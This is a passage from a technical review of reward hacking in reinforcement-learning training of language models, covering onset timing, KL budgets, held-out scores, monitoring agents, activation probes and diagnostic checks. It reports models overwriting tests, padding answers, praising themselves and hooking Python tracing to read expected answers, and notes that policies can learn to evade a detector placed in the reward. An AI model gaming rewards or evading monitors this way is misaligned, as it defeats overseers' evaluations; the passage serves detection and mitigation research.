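GPT-OSS can also be the slower family. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom fine-tuned two GPT-OSS models and two Olmo 3 models on about 70,000 synthetic documents describing three loopholes, then trained them on programming problems where those loopholes worked. Both Olmo models learned to hack with each of two seeds, and neither GPT-OSS model did. The families also differed in their earlier training. The Olmo models started from checkpoints without the usual post-training,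 while the GPT-OSS models were finished releases.

When the prompt described the hacks and told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack at most settings of the KL penalty. Olmo models started hacking sooner when the penalty was weaker or the prompt encouraged hacking. Golechha and colleagues also saw two onsets in some long runs. In one, Olmo 32B learned to hack, its reward collapsed to near zero, and it later learned to hack again. A rule that records only the first crossing would miss the second onset.

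In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov found that GPT-OSS 120b discovered its first hacks fairly easily, without documents or prompts that described them. Kimi K2.5, another open model, hacked in several of the same environments but never found a hack in one based on software repairs. It had hacked less before training, and the researchers had more trouble finding suitable training settings for it.

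Neither family therefore has a fixed speed that an engineer could use to correct an onset time. The engineer would have to base the correction on runs with the same starting model and a similar task.

### How much a late onset should change an engineer's mind

An example with invented numbers shows how these effects weaken the inference under Bayes' rule. Under a standard recipe, hacking typically begins at step 50 for misscaled rewards, step 150 for exploitable gaps and step 400 for evaluator blind spots. About two thirds of runs start hacking within a factor of 1.6 of the typical step for their flaw, which is close to the scatter estimated from SimHack. The example assumes that the three flaws are equally common and defines "late" as after step 300.

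Two other recipes delay every onset, one by a factor of two and the other by a factor of four. In the last row, the engineer doesn't know which of the three recipes applies and considers them equally likely. Each cell gives rounded percentages for misscaled rewards, gaps and blind spots, in that order.

| Recipe | Chance of a late onset given each flaw | Probability of each flaw after a late onset |
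|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 / 6 / 74 | 0 / 8 / 92 |
| Twice as slow | 1 / 50 / 99 | 0 / 33 / 66 |
| Four times as slow | 18 / 94 / 100 | 9 / 44 / 47 |
| Unknown | 6 / 50 / 91 | 4 / 34 / 62 |

A late onset raises the probability of a blind spot from 33 to 92 percent with the standard recipe, but only to 62 percent when the recipe is unknown. It multiplies the odds of a blind spot relative to a gap by 12 in the first case and by only 1.8 in the second.

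An engineer who knows that the recipe is slow can correct for it. If every onset comes twice as late, the cutoff moves from step 300 to step 600, and an onset after step 600 again means a blind spot is 92 percent likely. But an engineer who applies the standard times to a recipe that is four times as slow would be 92 percent confident in a blind spot when the correct figure is 47 percent.

The result also depends on how common each flaw is. If 60 percent of faulty rewards have a gap and the other two flaws account for 20 percent each, a late onset under an unknown recipe has a 61 percent chance of coming from a gap and a 37 percent chance of coming from a blind spot. Under the standard recipe, a blind spot would still be the most likely flaw, at 80 percent.

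An engineer usually knows the learning rate and the number of rollouts, but may not know how much a particular problem order delays hacking or whether a teacher model left a few hacks in the fine-tuning data. In the example, "recipe known" means knowing how all of these affect when hacking starts.

The example also favours the timing argument by assuming that all flaws of one kind have the same typical onset. The onsets of CHERRL's six blind spots scattered by a factor of about 2.4, compared with 1.6 in the example. If flaws of each kind vary that much, a late onset under the standard recipe triples the odds that the flaw is a blind spot rather than a gap, instead of multiplying them by 12.

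## How timing is used in monitoring and what must be checked besides

Engineers can act on the timing of reward hacking without knowing its cause, because stopping a run before the true reward falls limits the damage from any flaw. They do this by capping the KL divergence, tracking a held-out evaluation alongside the reward, or using a weak reward for only part of a run. The flaw remains, though, and will affect the next run unless someone finds and fixes it.

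### KL budgets and held-out scores

A KL budget limits how far the policy may move from its starting point before training stops. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the true reward peaked at a KL divergence that depended on the reward model. An engineer could therefore locate the peak once, with a better evaluator, and stop later runs against the same reward model at that divergence. Under their formula, stopping too early loses less of the gain than stopping too late. A run that stops at a quarter of the peak's KL keeps 85 percent of the maximum gain, while one that continues to four times the peak's KL keeps only 61 percent.

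A KL budget needs a fixed reference model, which some training recipes don't have. The main run in *DeepSeek-R1* replaced its reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the KL term in its loss measured only the distance from a recent policy. The supplement to the *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), explains that a policy can move far from its initial reference over thousands of steps, and that renewing the reference gives it room to explore while keeping training stable. But the logged KL then can't serve as a budget, so an engineer would have to calculate the divergence from the original model separately. If KL grew with the square of the number of steps, as it did in Gao and colleagues' runs without a KL penalty, that divergence after 10,400 steps would be 676 times the value logged at the end of a 400-step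 period.

The algorithm also affects how a KL penalty delays hacking. PPO subtracts the penalty from the reward at every token, so longer answers accumulate a larger penalty. GRPO adds an estimate of the KL divergence directly to the loss. According to the supplement, PPO's method may keep answers from growing, so a drift towards padded answers might start later under PPO than under GRPO, even with the same reward.

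A held-out evaluation is a more direct guide, provided that it measures what the reward leaves out. It can also be expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues had three frontier models grade answers every 25 steps, and they tested a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to these answers, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it.
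3. Subtract the first figure from the second.

The result is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy's answers without the rubric become more like those it would give with the rubric in view. In each of four runs, the result correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training judge's score peaked at or next to the final checkpoint in every run, so it gave no reason to stop.

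Any two quantities that both rise for much of a run will correlate strongly, so the position of the peak is a better test. One hundred steps is four evaluation intervals. The signal also can't detect a gap in the rubric. In the runs with the stronger judge, it kept approaching zero until the end, even though judges without the rubric rated the final model worse than the original.

Deng and colleagues offer a way to choose a stopping point before training starts. Their simulator predicts a distribution of onset times, and if an engineer stops training at the 20th percentile, four runs in five should end before hacking becomes dominant. The simulator is less impressive here than at predicting the median. Its error for this percentile averaged 7.9 percent, compared with 8.3 percent for predictions from five real runs, on a measure that penalises overestimates four times as heavily as underestimates.

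### A weak reward in the last 400 steps

The final reinforcement learning stage in *DeepSeek-R1* lasted 1,700 steps. Fixed rules scored mathematics, coding and logic problems, while learned reward models scored general requests for helpfulness and safety. The team added the general requests and their preference-based rewards only for the last 400 steps, because it had found that more steps with such a reward "may lead to reward hacking".

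The team had already tried to stop the helpfulness model from simply learning to favour long answers, a well-known bias. It trained the model on 66,000 pairs of answers and kept the preferred and rejected answers at comparable lengths. DeepSeek-V3 had judged each pair four times with the order of the answers randomised, and the team kept only pairs with a clear difference.

A chart in the *Nature* supplement covers roughly 700 steps of training with the helpfulness reward. The reward rises while the pass rate on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, falls. The pass-rate axis runs from 28 to 36 percent, so the drop is at most about 8 percentage points.

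The chart supports limiting the use of this reward but doesn't establish the flaw. The team attributes the decline to biases or inaccuracies in the reward model, which would make it a case of evaluator blind spots. But coding performance could also have fallen because training shifted the policy towards other kinds of answers. The same supplement describes a reward for keeping the reasoning in one language, which also slightly lowered a coding score. The team kept that reward because it wanted readable output. Separating these explanations would require regrading the general answers with a better judge.

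The limit of 400 steps also belongs to one recipe, and the same reward model could do the same damage sooner in another.

### An agent that reads the training log

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* describes an agent that dates the onset after a run from its saved rollouts. For each rollout, the agent is given the step, prompt, output, rubric and proxy score, but not the clean score or the planted bonus. It first compares outputs from early and late checkpoints and hypothesizes what has changed. It then measures the share of outputs with the suspected feature at several steps, narrows the interval in which that share rises, and reads high-scoring outputs near the boundary. If the evidence doesn't support any hypothesis, it finishes without raising an alarm.

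The researchers compared it with a monitor that reads one step at a time. The monitor judged three outputs, including the model's reasoning, at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The table uses their better-performing version of the agent.

| Planted feature | CHERRL's onset | Agent | Agent's description | Step-by-step monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise (VerInstruct) | 478 | 482 | commentary about the answer | 332 |
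| Lexical (VerInstruct) | 116 | 132 | wordiness and repeated "empower" | 169 |
| Format (VerInstruct) | 301 | 383 | format template | 283 |
| Lexical (HealthBench) | 91 | 86 | growing length, with "feel free" as evidence | missed |
| Tone (HealthBench) | 68 | 75 | padding with commentary | missed |
| Self-praise (HealthBench) | 460 | 454 | self-praise | missed |

The agent's estimates were off by a total of 120 steps across the six runs, with 82 of those steps in the format run. Even in that run, the estimate falls within the range of 301 to 443 that CHERRL's own thresholds produce. The step-by-step monitor missed three runs and was off by a total of 217 steps in the others. When it was shown the proxy scores, it still missed three runs, and its total error rose to 300 steps.

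The researchers attribute the misses to the monitor not comparing outputs over time. A single medical answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks polite, and the change is visible only when the answer is compared with earlier ones. The monitor also read just 48 outputs per run and used about a sixteenth as many tokens as the agent, so a larger sample might have caught some of the missed hacks. A general-purpose coding agent that used the same language model and could compare steps missed none of the runs and had a total error of 198 steps. That suggests the comparison matters more than the specialised tools.

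All six runs contained a hack, so the test can't measure the agent's false alarm rate. The two CHERRL runs in which hacking never began could have been used to measure it.

The agent can also date the onset accurately but misidentify the hack. With a different language model, it placed the onset of self-praise on HealthBench at step 459, one step from the reference, but called the hack a format template. An engineer who trusted that label would have looked for a fault in how the judge scores structure.

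The researchers recommend that human auditors follow a similar procedure: find a candidate shortcut, measure the share of outputs that use it at widely spaced checkpoints, and then read outputs from more closely spaced checkpoints where that share rises. A convincing report should include a baseline without the shortcut, the period of growth, and later outputs in which the policy still earns reward for it. Halving the interval six times narrows a 631-step run to about 10 steps, although small samples make each halving uncertain when a hack spreads slowly.

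Other monitors read the model's internal activations instead of its text. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI*, trained such a monitor before any hacking began, using the activations GPT-OSS-20B produced when it processed written examples of hacking and honest solutions. They then applied the monitor unchanged to the model after 360 steps of reinforcement learning. Among 553 answers, it flagged every hacked one and raised 14 false alarms, ten of them on answers that contained passages related to an exploit. The examples showed kinds of exploit the researchers already knew about, so the result doesn't establish that the monitor would recognise an unexpected kind. Any detector becomes a less reliable measure of onset once it is part of the reward, because the policy can then learn to evade it.

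### Warnings before a hack is common

All these methods find a hack after it has become visible, and reward variance peaks near takeoff, which is also too late to serve as a warning. EleutherAI tested whether its method of sampling where hacks are more common, then correcting for the difference, could reveal a hack that was still too rare to count. It fine-tuned a copy of GPT-OSS-20B, the donor, to write exploits without reasoning. It then let the donor reason and used the opening words of that reasoning to start answers from the model under study. If the donor is 1,000 times as likely as the model to write a certain opening, and 4 percent of the answers that follow are hacks, that opening contributes an estimate of 4 percent divided by 1,000, or 0.004 percent.

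The estimates were far too low until hacks had become fairly common. The table compares the estimates with hacking rates from ordinary sampling and gives the share of hacks whose reasoning contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass".

| Checkpoint | Estimated hacking rate | Measured rate | Hacks without such words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% | 3 of 4 |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% | 35 of 56 |
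| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% | 32 of 192 |

At checkpoint 15, the estimate was too low by a factor of about 90,000. Most early hacks looked accidental, because ordinary reasoning happened to end in code that exploited the checker. The donor's openings pointed towards deliberate hacking, so they missed the way most early hacks arose. Later exploits were generally more complicated, such as code that hooks into Python's tracing tools to read the expected answers, though EleutherAI notes exceptions.

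The trend in the estimates was more useful than their level. EleutherAI fitted a line to the estimates from the first few checkpoints and used its slope to predict whether the model would eventually use a type of exploit in more than 10 percent of answers. With data up to the third checkpoint, the slope was steeper in all six cases that later passed 10 percent than in any of the ten that did not.

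That perfect ranking came from an easy task. EleutherAI trained on exploits with supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning, and eight of the ten negative cases came from models trained on unrelated data, so the method mostly had to distinguish a model that was learning to exploit from models that weren't. In reinforcement learning, an engineer would need to predict which hacks will spread within a single run, including hacks for which nobody has prepared a donor.

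### Checks that separate the flaws

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported in 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance, and that it had renewed its efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour. An engineer who knows when reward hacking began still needs other evidence to decide what to fix, and five checks can help identify the flaw. The predictions below are inferences from published experiments, not an established protocol.

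| Check | Misscaled reward | Exploitable gap | Evaluator blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read rollouts from around the onset | Outputs do well on one part of the reward and badly on another part that counts for too little | Outputs satisfy the reward but lack something the designer wants | Outputs don't deserve the credit they received |
| Rescore saved rollouts with another evaluator | Both evaluators agree on each part | They agree on the same criteria, but a judge without those criteria prefers earlier outputs | The second evaluator rejects outputs that the first accepted |
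| Rerun from a checkpoint with one part reweighted | Some set of weights stops the hack and lets the true reward rise | The hack may slow or change form, but the omission remains | The hack may slow, but the false credit remains |
| Measure the base rate in the starting model | Often high | Often high for mild forms, low for extreme ones | Anywhere from very low to high |
| Repeat with new seeds | Usually the same direction, with a variable onset | Usually a similar drift, with a variable onset | Possibly a different hack, or none |

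Reading and rescoring are the easiest checks, because they use existing rollouts, and also the most informative. A reader first checks whether an output did what the reward credited it with doing. If it did not, the evaluator is at fault. If it did and the output is still poor, the reward either underweights the missing quality (misscaling) or omits it (a gap).

The second evaluator has to apply the same criteria as the first; otherwise, a disagreement could come from either a gap or a blind spot. Agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement, because judges can share errors. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their weak judge gave undeserved credit about seven times as often as their strong one, but that both made the same types of mistakes in nearly the same proportions.

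The rerun should start before the onset, because once a policy hacks often, it has nothing left to discover. It also needs a control run from the same checkpoint with the original weights. The change in weight has to be large enough to alter which outputs score higher. In the coding example, a program that overwrites the tests scores 2.5 after a 1-point penalty, while an honest failure scores 0.5. In a group with one such program and seven honest failures, GRPO gives the program an advantage of +2.65. Doubling the penalty lowers its score to 1.5 but leaves the advantage at +2.65, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation. A 4-point penalty lowers its score to −0.5, below the failures, and changes the advantage to −2.65. An engineer who tried only the doubled penalty could wrongly conclude that the weights didn't matter.

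Reweighting can also delay a hack not caused by misscaling. In CHERRL, a smaller bonus for a lexical feature delayed the onset, even though the flaw was a blind spot. A later onset alone therefore doesn't confirm misscaling. The rerun has to continue long enough to show whether the hack disappears and the true reward improves.

A hack's base rate, meaning how often it appears before training, helps explain the timing of onset more than it identifies the flaw. If the hack was already common before training, a long search can't explain a late onset. Finding a rare hack takes a large sample, about 3,000 outputs for a base rate of 1 in 1,000. Deng and colleagues drew about a million. Successful hacks need to be counted separately from failed attempts. Most early hacks in EleutherAI's results contained no sign of intent, which is a reason to classify outputs by what the code does.

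Rerunning training with new seeds takes more compute than any other check. Wong and colleagues train long enough for the behaviour to settle and report the share of seeds that hack, instead of relying on onset times. Estimating a typical onset time takes more runs than most engineers have the compute for. The standard deviation estimated from SimHack is about 45 percent, so the average of five runs is uncertain by about 20 percent, and reducing that to 10 percent takes about 20 runs. For SimHack's larger model, 20 runs would take nearly 1,000 GPU-hours. Ten runs of the smaller model take about 133, so testing seeds on a small model first may be worthwhile if the same hack appears there.

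### One run worked through

Mahmoud and colleagues published enough data on their medical run with GPT-4o-mini as the judge for most of these checks. The run's HealthBench score peaked at step 200. With the invented typical onsets of 50 steps for misscaling, 150 for an exploitable gap and 400 for a blind spot, and a scatter of a factor of 1.6, that timing would make an exploitable gap about 2.5 times as likely as a blind spot and nearly rule out misscaling.

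Rescoring leads to a different conclusion. The panel applied the same criteria as GPT-4o-mini and, from the first interval measured, unanimously rejected many of the policy's new credits. The judge therefore had blind spots that the policy was benefiting from long before step 200. The peak marked when the harm began to outweigh the genuine improvement.

No search was necessary because the starting model's answers already received undeserved credit often enough for training to reinforce it from the first steps. On a sample of these answers, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3 percent of all criteria, compared with 4.8 percent for GPT-OSS-120B.

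Switching to a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, removed the peak but left a second flaw in place. When the panel judged answers without the rubric, it still preferred the original model.

That second flaw could be a gap or a misscaled reward, because the rubrics did include some criteria for being correct or avoiding faults, but gave them little weight. The published satisfaction rates allow a rough test. The trained model satisfied criteria that require something to be present 14.9 percentage points more often than the original model did, and satisfied the correctness and avoidance criteria 2.0 points less often. If the two groups had equal weight, the trained model would still score about 6.5 points higher. It would score lower than the original only if the correctness and avoidance criteria carried more than 88 percent of the weight.

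The existing criteria therefore barely measure the faults that the panel noticed without the rubric, which suggests missing criteria more than wrong weights. However, the calculation only rescores the same two models, and a policy trained under new weights might behave differently. Mahmoud and colleagues list reweighting and adding specific criteria for faults as next steps.

The experiment used only one seed per setting, so the spread of onsets is unknown. In repeat runs with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of rejected credits rose by a similar amount, so the blind spots are not limited to one small model. Repairing this reward would require a more accurate judge and new criteria for errors and padding. An engineer who looked only at the timing would have seen a need only for the new criteria.
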